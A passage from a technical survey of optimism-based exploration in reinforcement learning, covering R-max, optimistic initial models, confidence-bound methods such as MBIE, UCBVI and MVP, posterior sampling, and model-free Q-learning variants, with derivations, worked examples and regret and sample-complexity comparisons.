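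*Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008) adapted shaping to model-based agents, and *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes and Kudenko, 2009) showed how an agent could learn the potential while it acts. In R-max, U(s,a) serves the same purpose as the potential, because planning leaves the value of an unknown state-action pair at U(s,a) until the agent has tried that pair m times.

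Szita and Lőrincz wanted the agent to use its data sooner than that. Their algorithm, the optimistic initial model (OIM), keeps R-max's fictitious state under the name "Garden of Eden", with a reward R_max that the designer chooses. The agent's model starts with one imaginary trial of every state-action pair, which led to this state. After n real trials of a pair, the model therefore gives it a probability of 1/(n + 1) of leading to the Garden of Eden, and only new experience, not planning, can change that probability.

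In the two-action example, OIM computes the same estimates as Q-learning with rates of 1/(n + 1), with R_max in place of Q₀. The two methods differ when rewards are discounted. In the state with one worthless action, OIM's estimate after n trials is V_max/(1 + n(1 − γ)), where V_max = R_max/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, this estimate halves after 100 trials, whereas Q-learning's takes 2 × 10³⁰ trials to halve. Q-learning is slower because it mixes old inflated estimates into each new one, while OIM recalculates all values from its current records.

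OIM also stores the value from real rewards separately from the value from the Garden of Eden, and acts on their sum. A designer can therefore switch exploration off at any time, or set R_max very high without distorting the agent's estimates of real reward.

Szita and Lőrincz compared OIM with published results for other algorithms. The table gives total rewards over 5,000 steps for the first two tasks, and over the last of eight learning phases for the other three. Bayesian DP plans with a probability distribution over possible models.

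| Task | Largest real reward | R_max in OIM | OIM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 10,000 | 2,000 | 3.20 million | 3.17 million (MBIE) |
| SixArms | 6,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 million | 9.5 million (MBIE with a bonus) |
| Chain | 10 | 0.5 | 3,643 | 3,643 (Bayesian DP) |
| Loop | 2 | 10 | 400 | 399 (Bayesian DP, ε-greedy) |
| FlagMaze | 3 | 0.005 | 1,171 | 1,864 (Bayesian DP) |

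R-max earned 3.01 million on RiverSwim but only 2.8 million on SixArms, where waiting for m trials loses a lot of reward. In a sixth task, a maze of 50 by 50 cells with decoy goals worth half the real one, OIM learned to collect 99.8 per cent of the possible reward in all 20 runs, after 31,000 steps on average. An ε-greedy agent with 20 per cent random actions never reached 95 per cent.

The values of R_max in these experiments vary widely, and some are not optimistic at all. In Chain, the model assigned untried actions 0.5 per step, which undervalues them because an optimal policy earns about 3.7. OIM still did well. In FlagMaze, R_max was 0.005, while an optimal policy earns about 0.09 per step. OIM led all other methods in the first phase, then hardly improved, and ended at 62 per cent of the optimum. The low R_max may be part of the reason. Bayesian DP, which reached 99 per cent, also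 had the advantage of knowing in advance which states could follow which.

OIM has a polynomial bound on its number of bad steps, but only for a far higher R_max. If R⁰ is the largest real reward and the agent may fall short of the optimum by εR⁰, the proof requires

R_max = 12R⁰ · ln(2SAm/δ)/(ε(1 − γ)²)

where m is the number of trials after which the proof treats a pair as known. With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1, δ = 0.1 and real rewards of at most 1, this comes to about 31,000.

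The requirement is so high because the Garden of Eden's contribution shrinks as 1/n, while the sampling error it has to cover shrinks only as 1/√n. To be just large enough after 10,000 trials, the contribution must start 100 times larger than necessary.

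## Confidence bounds in place of a fixed visit count

The optimistic initial model loses its optimism faster than the sampling error shrinks. The problem with R-max is that its optimism about a state-action pair doesn't shrink until the m-th try, and then it vanishes. A confidence bound makes optimism shrink at the same rate as the sampling error, so the agent overestimates each pair's value by roughly as much as sampling error could distort the estimate.

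### Optimism graded by evidence

Suppose values lie between 0 and 10, and an agent is testing an action worth 2 in a state where it already knows another action is worth 5. With m = 1,000, R-max keeps its estimate for the worse action at 10 until the agent has tried it 1,000 times, although a few dozen tries are enough to make a value above 5 very unlikely.

Rao and Whiteson (2012), in *V-MAX*, proposed a mild correction. Their agent assumes only that the m − n tries still to come will return the maximum, so its estimate after n tries is

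(n/m) · (value computed from the data) + (1 − n/m) · V_max

V-MAX has the same proven bound on bad steps as R-max, so R-max doesn't get a better guarantee by ignoring the first m − 1 results. The table compares both with a confidence bound that has a failure probability of 0.001, assuming for simplicity that the observed average is always exactly 2.

| Tries n | R-max | V-MAX | Confidence bound |
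|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |

The agent gives up the poor action after 1,000 tries with R-max, 626 with V-MAX and 39 with the confidence bound. If the action were worth 4.9, the confidence bound would require about 35,000 tries. R-max would still stop at 1,000, with too little data to tell 4.9 from 5. In general, an agent using a confidence bound tries a poor action a number of times proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference in value between that action and the best one.

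### Deriving the bonus

Hoeffding's inequality concerns the average of n independent samples that lie between 0 and b. The probability that this average falls short of the true mean by x or more is at most e^(−2nx²/b²). Setting this equal to a failure probability δ′ and solving for x gives

x = b · √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n))

The sample average plus x is therefore at least the true mean, except with probability δ′. For b = 10 and δ′ = 0.001, x is 18.6/√n, which gives the last column of the table. To halve the bonus, the agent needs four times as many tries.

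In an MDP, an action's value also depends on where it leads. After each try, consider the quantity r + γV*(s′). It lies between 0 and V_max, and its mean is Q*(s,a). If R̂ is the average observed reward and T̂ the observed frequencies of the next states, Hoeffding's inequality gives

R̂(s,a) + γ · Σ T̂(s,a,s′) · V*(s′) + β/√n ≥ Q*(s,a), where β = V_max · √(ln(1/δ′)/2)

The agent can't compute the left-hand side because it doesn't know V*. The inequality still holds, because V* doesn't depend on the agent's data.

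With this margin, the induction that preserves optimism under exact updates also works for updates from samples, and the agent can use its own estimates in place of V*. In a task that lasts H steps, the estimated and true values are both zero after the last step. If the estimates for step h + 1 are all at least V*, using them cannot lower the left-hand side, so the new estimate for step h is at least Q*. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to step 1. The agent can also cap every estimate at V_max, since Q* is never higher.

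In Strehl and Littman's MBIE-EB ("MBIE with exploration bonus"), the agent solves its estimated MDP after adding β/√n to the reward of each state-action pair, where n is the number of visits to that pair. Their proof for discounted rewards uses the same induction over rounds of value iteration, starting with all value estimates at V_max.

The bonus stays large for a long time. With S = 10, A = 2, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and m = 10 million, the formula gives β = 33, so the bonus exceeds V_max for the first 11 tries. After ten million tries it has fallen to 0.01, but the agent's model can include it at every step. This adds up to 0.1 in value, as much as the whole permitted error when ε = 0.1.

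### Bounding the model or bounding the next value

The original MBIE bounds the model itself. For each pair, it computes an interval for the mean reward and a set of plausible next-state distributions. A distribution is plausible if its differences from the observed frequencies add up to at most

√(2 · (ln(2^S − 2) + ln(1/δ′))/n)

The agent then plans with the plausible rewards and distributions that give the highest values. To find the best distribution for a pair, it shifts as much probability as the limit allows from the worst next states to the best one. Suppose three next states have estimated values of 10, 5 and 0 and observed frequencies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the limit is 0.4, the agent moves 0.2 from the worst to the best, which raises the average from 4.5 to 6.5.

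UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010, applies the same idea to average reward. It finds the best policy for the most favourable plausible MDP and follows it until its visit count for some state-action pair has doubled. Its regret bound depends on the diameter, a measure of how long the agent needs to get from one state to another.

The term ln(2^S − 2) is almost proportional to S. It comes from considering every set of next states, as in the calculation of m for R-max. Shifting probability within MBIE's limit can raise the average next value by at most

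V_max · √((S · ln 2 + ln(1/δ′))/(2n))

MBIE-EB's bonus is the same expression without the S · ln 2 term. For δ′ = 10⁻¹⁰, MBIE needs 1.3 times as many tries as MBIE-EB to reach the same margin when S = 10, and 31 times as many when S = 1,000. MBIE has the extra term because its limit covers errors in the average of any set of next-state values, but optimism only requires a margin for one set, V*.

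Yet Strehl and Littman's bound has the same factor of S² for both algorithms. The proof needs accuracy as well as optimism, and accuracy depends on the agent's own value estimates, not on V*. The same lucky results may lead the agent to overestimate both the probability of reaching a state and its value. To rule this out, the proof requires the whole distribution to be accurate.

UCBVI ("upper confidence bound value iteration"), by Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), uses bonuses like MBIE-EB's in episodic tasks, but its analysis avoids most of this cost. Let V be the agent's estimates, and P̂ and P the observed and true transition probabilities. The error in the predicted next value splits into two parts:

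(P̂ − P)V = (P̂ − P)V* + (P̂ − P)(V − V*)

The part with V* involves a fixed function, so bounding it requires no factor of S. The part with V − V* depends on the data and does require one, but it shrinks as the estimates approach V*. For K episodes of H steps, with separate transition probabilities at each step, Chen and colleagues give UCBVI's regret, up to logarithmic factors, as

√(SAH³K) + S²AH³

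The factor S² appears only in the term that does not grow with K. They also note that UCRL2's analysis, applied to episodic tasks, gives a regret at least √(H²S) times the optimal one, a factor of about 32 when S = H = 10.

### What the variance saves

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the samples. An action that always leads to the same state gets the same bonus as one that leads to the best or the worst state with equal probability, although sampling error can hardly mislead the agent about the action with only one outcome. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance instead. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it gives a bonus of

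√(variance/n) + V_max/n

With V_max = 10 and 10,000 tries, an action with no variance gets a bonus of 0.001, compared with 0.1 from Hoeffding's inequality.

The saving extends beyond predictable actions. An episode's total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H². This variance is the sum of the variances from the individual steps, so the H steps together contribute at most H², but Hoeffding's inequality allows for H² at every step, or H³ in all. Regret depends on the square root of the total, so the saving is a factor of √H.

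*PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, by Lattimore and Hutter, gives a similar example for discounted rewards. An error in one transition probability p changes a state's value by about 1/(1 − γ)² times the error. With Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the value to within ε takes on the order of 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) tries. But p is above γ in this example, so the variance p(1 − p) is below 1 − γ, and Bernstein's inequality reduces the exponent of 1 − γ from four to three. For γ = 0.9, the agent needs a tenth as many tries.

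### How close the bounds are to the limit

In 2008, the known upper and lower bounds on the number of bad steps in a discounted MDP were very far apart. With S = 10, A = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the upper bound for R-max and MBIE was 2 × 10¹¹, while the best lower bound that Strehl and Littman could cite, of order SA/(ε(1 − γ)), was 2,000. Later work closed most of this gap. The table shows the bounds for the same example, omitting constants and logarithms.

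| Result | Formula | Bad steps |
|---|---|---|
| R-max, MBIE, MBIE-EB | S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Mormax | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)⁶) | 2 × 10⁹ |
| UCRL-γ, any MDP | S²A/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | 2 × 10⁷ |
| UCRL-γ, at most two next states per pair | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | 2 × 10⁶ |
| Lower bound for every algorithm | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | 2 × 10⁶ |

UCRL-γ is Lattimore and Hutter's discounted version of UCRL, with Bernstein intervals. Their best bound assumes that each state-action pair can lead to at most two next states and that the agent knows which two. One probability then describes the pair's transitions, so the agent needs only one confidence interval per pair. To cover other MDPs, they replace each transition with a tree of two-way branches, which adds about 2S states per pair and a factor of S to the bound. They thought the assumption was unnecessary but could not remove it, because the agent's value estimates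 depend on the same data as its transition frequencies.

Their lower bound does not depend on this assumption. It comes from an MDP in which the agent chooses among actions that each lead to a very good or a very bad state. All actions have even odds except one, which leads to the good state slightly more often (66 per cent of the time at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1). The agent stays in the good or bad state for a long time before it can choose again, and telling the actions apart takes on the order of 1/(ε²(1 − γ)²) tries per action.

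The remaining factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from a waiting state before the choice, where the agent spends about 1/(1 − γ) steps and its actions make no difference. Kakade's measure counts each of these steps as bad if the agent will choose wrongly afterwards. So this part of the lower bound reflects how the theory counts mistakes as well as how hard the actions are to tell apart.

The numbers in the table are useful only for comparing how the bounds grow. As published, Mormax collects samples in batches of

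m = (1800γ²V_max²/(ε²(1 − γ)²)) · ln(144γS²A²V_max/(δε(1 − γ)))

With δ = 0.1, this comes to 29 billion tries for each pair in the example. One batch for one pair is more than ten times the total in the table. Szita and Szepesvári improved the growth rate, but with the settings its proof requires, their algorithm is no more practical than R-max.

### Episodic tasks, where the rates now match

For episodic tasks, UCBVI's regret matches the lower bound only once K exceeds about S³AH³. With S = 10, A = 2 and H = 10, that is two million episodes, and until about 20,000 episodes its bound is no better than HK, the maximum possible regret. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) aimed to close the remaining gap when data are scarce. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this setting as solved even for the smallest samples.

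The algorithm that achieves this is MVP ("Monotonic Value Propagation"), a variant of UCBVI. With high probability and up to logarithmic factors, its regret is at most

min(√(SAH³K), HK)

for every K, which matches the lower bound. In the example, this becomes better than HK after about 200 episodes instead of 20,000.

MVP's main change is to update its model of a pair only when the pair's count at a given step reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If these update times were fixed in advance, the observed frequencies at step h would be independent of the estimated values for step h + 1, because those come from data about later steps. So bounding the error would require no extra factor of S.

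The update times depend on the data, so the proof has to cover every sequence of counts that might occur. If the agent updated after every visit, there would be far too many sequences to cover. With doubling, each pair is updated only about 20 times per step of the episode in a million episodes, and covering all the possible sequences adds only logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody has shown UCBVI to be worse than MVP, so UCBVI's weaker bound may be due to the proof rather than the algorithm.

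MVP needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of optimal. An agent with a simulator, which could test any state-action pair at any time, would need as many samples in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. So by this measure, having to travel to the pairs it wants to test adds almost nothing to the amount of data the agent needs, provided that it starts afresh after each episode.

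The independence argument requires each step of the episode to have its own transition probabilities and its own data. It fails if the probabilities are the same at every step, because a sensible agent then pools the data across steps. As of November 2026, Chen and colleagues list achieving an optimal rate at every sample size as an open problem, both for episodic tasks with shared probabilities and for discounted MDPs.

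### What a confidence bound takes for granted

A confidence bound is valid only if its assumptions about noise are true. Hoeffding's inequality requires a known range, though not a particular distribution. Suppose the designer believes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, but one action gives a reward of 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing. Its mean reward is 1. There is a 90 per cent chance that the agent's first 100 tries all give zero, and a bound meant to fail once in a thousand times would then put the action's mean below 0.19. Some early extensions of interval estimation to MDPs used intervals based on the normal distribution, an assumption that Strehl and Littman called questionable.

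The designer must also divide the failure probability among all the bounds the agent uses. R-max needs one bound per pair. MBIE needs up to m per pair, because it acts on a new estimate after each try. With 20 pairs and m = 10 million, that makes 200 million bounds for rewards and as many for transitions. To keep the total failure probability below 10 per cent, each bound can fail with probability at most 1 in 4 billion. This increases the bonus only modestly, because the bonus grows with the square root of the logarithm of the inverse of that probability. For the same margin, an agent needs about seven times as many tries as it would with a single bound that fails 5 per cent of the time.

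Finally, the environment must stay the same. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and another averages 0.2, with rewards between 0 and 1. Using a bound with a failure probability of 0.001, the agent drops the poorer action after about 40 tries. If that action later starts giving 0.9, the agent never detects the change. MBIE also ignores all results after the m-th try of a pair, even if the agent keeps choosing it. The proof needs this rule to limit the number of policy changes, but Strehl and Littman found in experiments that MBIE did better without it.

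### Over-exploration in small environments

Strehl and Littman compared R-max, E3 and both versions of MBIE over 5,000 steps, choosing the best settings for each. In RiverSwim, a line of six states, swimming left with the current is easy and leads to a reward of 5. Swimming right often fails but can eventually lead to a reward of 10,000. All four algorithms found the large reward.

The algorithms differed clearly on SixArms, where each of six actions from a central state can lead to a different room, and the rooms that are hardest to reach give the highest rewards. R-max and E3 did badly at every setting of m. They settled too early on a poor room when m was low and wasted many tries on clearly bad actions when it was high. Both versions of MBIE quickly ruled out the bad actions.

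The best settings were far below what the theory requires. For MBIE-EB, the best β was 0.4 times the maximal reward in RiverSwim and 0.8 times in SixArms. With δ = 0.1 and at most 5,000 tries per state-action pair, the theoretical formula gives a β of about 53 times the maximal reward in RiverSwim and 55 times in SixArms. The original MBIE did best in RiverSwim with the margin for transitions set to zero, although that task is hard because its transitions are uncertain. The experiments therefore support matching optimism to the amount of evidence, but bonuses as large as the proofs require would have caused far too much exploration.

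Rao and Whiteson averaged their SixArms results over 1,000 runs of 25,000 steps each. V-MAX earned about as much as MBIE-EB and far more than R-max. Mormax, which had the best theoretical bound of the four, did worst. It discards old batches of samples when new ones give a lower value, so a single batch that misses a rare transition can make it drop a good action. Avoiding this requires larger batches and more exploration.

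They also designed an environment called Anchor to test whether MBIE-EB settles too early for moderate rewards. In three of its four states, several actions give an immediate reward and leave the agent where it is. Another action gives no reward but occasionally leads to the fourth state, where the reward is 100 per step. V-MAX clearly beat MBIE-EB here, while R-max and Mormax spent long periods collecting 40 or 60 per step. V-MAX also did about equally well with any sufficiently large m, whereas MBIE-EB needed careful tuning. A bonus small enough to do well in SixArms may be too small elsewhere, and an agent in an unknown environment can't run tuning experiments first.

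### Whether optimism is needed

An agent can also explore by acting on a random guess about its environment. In posterior sampling, the agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every MDP it might be in, and updates it with data. At the start of each episode, it draws one MDP from the updated distribution and follows that MDP's optimal policy until the episode ends. Its guesses about poorly known state-action pairs vary widely, so it sometimes overestimates their value and tries them. Because it keeps the same guess for a whole episode, it can carry out long sequences of actions that choosing each action at random would almost never produce.

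Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, found that posterior sampling had far lower regret than UCRL2 in simulations, which they attributed to the way optimistic algorithms add up uncertainty. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and the estimate for each step has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors partly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of only 1. An agent that adds two standard deviations at every step adds 20 to its estimate of the plan's value, when adding 2 would usually be enough. It therefore keeps testing plans that are very unlikely to be good, given its data. Osband and Van Roy argued that an optimistic algorithm without this flaw would probably be computationally intractable.

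UCBVI, which Osband helped develop, weakened this argument in the same year. It needs only ordinary value iteration, and its regret grows at the optimal rate once there are enough episodes. Its guarantee also holds in every MDP, whereas Osband and Van Roy's bound is an average over MDPs drawn from the agent's prior. If the prior is wrong, that average may be a poor guide to regret in the agent's actual MDP. But UCBVI still adds a bonus at every step, and posterior sampling could perform much better in practice because the optimal rate ignores constants and logarithms.

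Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, kept the bonus but made it shrink as β/(1 + n). They proved that this rate is too fast for a PAC-MDP guarantee. If a bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n by a power of n, then for any fixed β there is an MDP in which the agent may keep making mistakes of some fixed size forever.

For example, suppose β = 10, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0. After 1,600 tries of the better action, its average reward has a standard error of 0.0125, and the bonus is about 0.006. There is then about a 10 per cent chance that the average plus the bonus is below 0.5, in which case the agent permanently abandons the better action. A larger β would prevent this here but fail if the actions' expected rewards were closer. Szita and Lőrincz's optimistic initial model can have a guarantee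 although its optimism shrinks as 1/n, because it raises R_max as ε falls.

Kolter and Ng did not think their agent explored too little, because they compared it with the agent that earns the most on average under the prior. They proved that theirs comes close to that agent on all but a polynomial number of steps. The optimal agent also stops exploring when the expected gain no longer justifies the loss. With γ = 0.9, finding the better action above adds at most 0.1 to the discounted reward, so thousands of tries may not be worthwhile. The PAC-MDP criterion does not account for that trade-off, but it protects a designer whose prior is wrong.

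Lattimore and Szepesvári (2017) raised a different objection in *The End of Optimism?*. Optimistic agents never take an action they know to be poor, even if they would learn a lot about the other actions from it. Suppose three actions have mean rewards that depend on two unknown numbers, x and y. The mean reward is x for action a, 0.99x + 0.02y for b, and y for c. The true values are x = 1 and y = 0, so a is best, but b would be better if y were above 0.5. With noise of variance 1, an agent can rule out this possibility over T steps with the least loss of reward by taking c about 8 ln T times, losing 1 each time.

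An optimistic agent stops taking c after about 2 ln T tries, once it is confident that y is below 1. It then has to learn the rest from b, whose reward hardly depends on y. This takes about 15,000 ln T tries, at a loss of 0.01 each. Over a million steps, the agent loses about 2,100 in total, compared with 110 for an agent that keeps testing c. The ratio of these losses grows without limit as the difference between a and b shrinks. Lattimore and Szepesvári proved that posterior sampling has the same weakness.

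Their result concerns the regret on one fixed problem as T grows without limit, so it doesn't contradict the worst-case rates for UCBVI and MVP. The example also depends on the actions sharing the unknown numbers x and y. In a table with a separate entry for each action, the agent would learn nothing about b by trying c, so taking an action known to be poor would have no such benefit.

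## Keeping Q-learning optimistic without a model

Plain Q-learning gradually replaces its optimistic initial values with noisy samples. Even-Dar and Mansour's proof requires initial values high enough to withstand this, but they are too high to be practical. Q-learning stores only its values, so it cannot recompute them from records as a model-based agent can. Kakade left open whether an agent must learn the whole model to act near-optimally, and nobody proved that a model-free algorithm was PAC-MDP until 2006.

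Researchers have since found two ways to keep Q-learning optimistic. The agent can collect a batch of samples before it changes an estimate, or it can add a bonus to every sample.

### Updating in batches

Strehl and Li (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Delayed Q-learning, which starts all estimates at V_max and always acts greedily. After each step the agent computes the usual Q-learning target, r + γ · max Q(s′,a′), but only adds it to a running total for that state-action pair. Once it has m targets, it calculates

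new estimate = average of the m targets + ε₁

and adopts this only if it is at least ε₁ below the current estimate. Otherwise the estimate stays as it is, so no estimate ever rises.

In the earlier example, action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, action B always gives 0.5, and γ = 0. Both estimates start at 1, with m = 5,000 and ε₁ = 0.03. If the agent starts with A, the average reward over 5,000 tries will be close to 0.6, and A's estimate drops to about 0.63. B now has the higher estimate, so the agent chooses B until 5,000 tries bring its estimate down to 0.53. The agent then returns to A.

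A's estimate can fall below its true value only if a whole batch averages less than 0.57. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has a probability of at most 0.00012 per batch. Plain Q-learning with the same initial values and learning rates of 1/(n + 1) abandoned A in two runs out of three. However, the protection comes with a large loss of reward, because the 5,000 tries of B lose 500 in expectation.

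The general proof of optimism extends the earlier induction to batches. If the agent could use V* in its targets, a large enough batch would almost certainly average above Q*(s,a) − ε₁. As long as the estimates so far are optimistic, the actual targets are at least as high, so adding ε₁ to their average gives a new estimate of at least Q*(s,a).

### Switching learning off

Even a tiny probability of a misleading batch matters if the agent collects batches forever. In the example, one of A's batches would eventually average less than 0.57. Delayed Q-learning therefore keeps a LEARN flag for each state-action pair and collects targets for a pair only while its flag is on.

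All flags start on. A pair's flag turns off when a full batch fails to produce an update and no estimate in the table has changed since that batch began. If another estimate changed during the batch, some of the batch's targets are out of date, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the pair's estimate is right, and the flag stays on. A flag that is off turns back on when any estimate changes, because the pair's estimate may now be too high.

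In the example, A's second batch again averages about 0.6. The new estimate would be 0.63, which is no lower than the current one, so the update fails. B's estimate has not changed since the batch began, so the algorithm turns off A's flag. The agent then takes A forever and learns nothing more.

The flags make the number of batches finite. Each update lowers an estimate by at least ε₁, and no estimate can fall below zero, so the whole run contains at most SA·V_max/ε₁ updates. A pair can complete at most one batch more than this number. With S = 10, A = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε₁ = 1/300, the agent makes at most 60,000 updates and completes at most 1.2 million batches. The proof divides the permitted failure probability among these batches, which leads to

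m = ((1 + γV_max)²/(2ε₁²)) · ln(3SA(1 + SA·V_max/ε₁)/δ)

For δ = 0.1, m is about 78 million. The number of batches affects m only through the logarithm.

### "Known" without a visit count

To apply the theorem with the three conditions (optimism, accuracy and bounded learning), the proof needs a set K of known pairs. For R-max, these are the pairs with m tries. For Delayed Q-learning, Strehl and colleagues use the Bellman residual instead:

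Q_t(s,a) − (R(s,a) + γ · Σ T(s,a,s′) · V_t(s′))

The residual of a state-action pair is the amount by which an exact update would lower its estimate. A pair is known if its residual is at most 3ε₁. The agent can't compute the residual because it doesn't know R or T, but the residual is used only in the proof.

By this definition, a pair can be known before the agent has tried it. For example, if γ = 0.9 and all estimates start at 10, an exact update for a pair that gives the maximum reward of 1 yields 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the residual is zero. A pair the agent has tried millions of times can also become unknown if the estimates for its successor states fall.

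While the agent stays among known state-action pairs, its value estimates overstate its expected return by at most 3ε₁ per step, or 3ε₁/(1 − γ) in total. Setting ε₁ = ε(1 − γ)/3 limits the total to ε, as the accuracy condition requires.

For an unknown pair, an exact update would lower the estimate by more than 3ε₁. With high probability, a batch's average is less than ε₁ above the exact value, so it is more than 2ε₁ below the current estimate. After the agent adds ε₁, the drop is still more than ε₁, and the update succeeds. A batch that began while the pair was still known can fail, but the next one will succeed. The agent can therefore try an unknown pair at most 2m times before an update, which bounds the number of escapes.

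The table gives the resulting bound for the earlier example with S = 10, A = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Margin ε₁ | ε(1 − γ) | 0.01 |
| Batch size m | V_max²/ε₁² | 10⁶ |
| Updates | SA·V_max/ε₁ | 2 × 10⁴ |
| Updates and escapes ζ | m · SA·V_max/ε₁ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Bad steps | V_max · ζ/(ε(1 − γ)) | 2 × 10¹³ |

With V_max = 1/(1 − γ), the bound on the number of bad steps is SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸). This answered Kakade's question, because the bound grows with SA, the number of state-action values, rather than with S²A, the number of transition probabilities.

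The factor of S disappears because each batch has to estimate only one average. The estimates for the next states are fixed when the batch begins, and later changes can only lower them. R-max instead reuses its samples in every later plan, so it needs the whole distribution to be accurate.

However, Delayed Q-learning discards each batch after one use, and a pair may need thousands of batches. In the example, its bound is a hundred times larger than R-max's. Its bound is smaller than R-max's only when S exceeds 1/(ε(1 − γ)²), which here means more than 1,000 states. Mormax later achieved a better bound than either algorithm's, but it stores a model.

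### A bonus in every update

Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, kept the usual update after every step and added a confidence bonus. Their agent acts in episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. It has a separate estimate for each pair at each step h of the episode, and all estimates start at H, the highest possible value. On the t-th visit to a pair at step h, it sets

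Q_h(s,a) ← (1 − α_t) · Q_h(s,a) + α_t · (r + V_{h+1}(s′) + b_t)

where

α_t = (H + 1)/(H + t) and b_t = c · √(H³ · ln(SAT/p)/t)

Here T is the total number of steps in the run, p is the permitted failure probability and c is a constant. V_{h+1}(s′) is the highest estimate in the next state, capped at H. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate.

The learning rate on the first visit is α₁ = 1, so the first update completely replaces the initial value, as in the other provably efficient algorithms that Neustroev and de Weerdt unify. From then on, the bonuses keep the estimates optimistic.

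The agent may not try every action straight away, because the early bonuses are very large. With S = 10, A = 2, H = 10, a million episodes, p = 0.1 and c = 1, the first bonus is 146, although no true value exceeds 10. An action the agent has just tried therefore looks better than an untried one, and the agent repeats it in that state for at least 200 visits before the action's estimate drops below 10. The high initial estimates only ensure that the agent can't settle on an action whose estimate is below H while others remain untried.

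Q-learning can also be kept optimistic without high initial estimates. The algorithm by Rashid and colleagues starts all estimates at the lowest possible value. When choosing actions, it adds a term C/(t + 1)^M, which is large for an untried action and shrinks rapidly with the number of visits t if M is large. In Neustroev and de Weerdt's comparison, this algorithm has the same regret bound as the one that starts its estimates at H.

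### Why a plain average forgets too slowly

With α_t = 1/t, each estimate would be the plain average of all its targets. The early targets contain inflated estimates for the next step, and a plain average gives them as much weight as later ones.

Suppose each step of an episode has one state and one action, and there are no rewards, so the true values are zero. All estimates start at H, and we leave out the bonus. After the first episode, the estimate for the last step is correct. The estimate for the step before it averages one inflated target of H with zeros from later episodes, so after n episodes it is H/n. Each earlier step averages the slowly falling estimates of the step after it.

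The estimate for the first step takes about 9,000 episodes to fall to half its initial value when H = 10, and about 190 million when H = 20. This time grows roughly as e^H, and an agent with a choice of actions could spend most of it on a worthless path. With α_t = (H + 1)/(H + t), the estimate halves within a few dozen episodes for both values of H.

The faster rate works because it gives more weight to recent targets. When H = 10 and the agent has visited a pair 1,000 times, the last 100 visits have 68 per cent of the weight and the first 500 have about 0.05 per cent. Jin and colleagues also considered a rate of 1/√t, but that rate puts so much weight on the latest visits that the estimates become very noisy.

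In their proof, the error from a single visit enters all later estimates for the same state-action pair, with weights that sum to exactly 1 + 1/H. Passing the error back through H steps therefore multiplies it by at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is less than e (about 2.7). With a learning rate of 1/t, the weights for an error on the first visit are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

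Because forgetting leaves only about the last 1/H of the visits with much influence, t visits reduce noise only about as much as t/H equally weighted ones. The bonus therefore has to be of order √(H³/t), whereas H/√t would be enough if all visits counted equally.

Neustroev and de Weerdt proposed a more general learning rate, (λH + 1)/(λH + t^ω), partly because earlier work on discounted problems had found that rates of about 1/t^0.8 perform best. Their regret bound is weaker for ω = 0.8, where it grows as T^0.6, than for ω = 1, where it grows as √T.

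### Regret, with and without a model

Jin and colleagues prove regret of at most √(SAH⁵K) over K episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound for any algorithm is √(SAH³K), which is smaller by a factor of H. The corresponding bounds on the number of episodes needed to find a policy of a given accuracy differ by a factor of H², or 100 when H = 10.

A bonus based on Bernstein's inequality reduces the main term to √(SAH⁴K). The agent has to store only a few more numbers for each state-action pair, to track the variance of the next state's estimated value. But the bound also gains a term of √(S³A³H⁹) that doesn't depend on K, and Jin and colleagues could not tell whether this term is unavoidable or comes from their proof.

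The table compares both versions with MVP, the model-based algorithm that matches the lower bound. Its last column shows when each bound falls below HK, the largest possible regret, for S = 10, A = 2 and H = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Memory | Regret bound | Episodes until the bound is below HK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Hoeffding bonus | SAH | √(SAH⁵K) | 20,000 |
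| Q-learning, Bernstein bonus | SAH | √(SAH⁴K) + √(S³A³H⁹) | 310,000 |
| MVP | S²AH | √(SAH³K) | 200 |

In this example, the Bernstein bonus has the better bound only after about 8.6 million episodes.

Delayed Q-learning does much worse by this measure. Jin and colleagues convert its guarantee into regret of order T^(4/5), ignoring the other factors. For a million steps, T^(4/5) is about 63,000 and √T is 1,000. The designer also has to choose ε to suit the length of the run to get this rate, as with any guarantee for a single ε. Q-learning with bonuses requires the length of the run too, but only for the logarithm in its bonus.

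### Variance reduction

Much of the remaining gap to MVP comes from forgetting, because an estimate that relies on recent visits is noisier than one that uses them all. Variance-reduced methods get round this by splitting the value of the next state into two parts:

V = V_ref + (V − V_ref)

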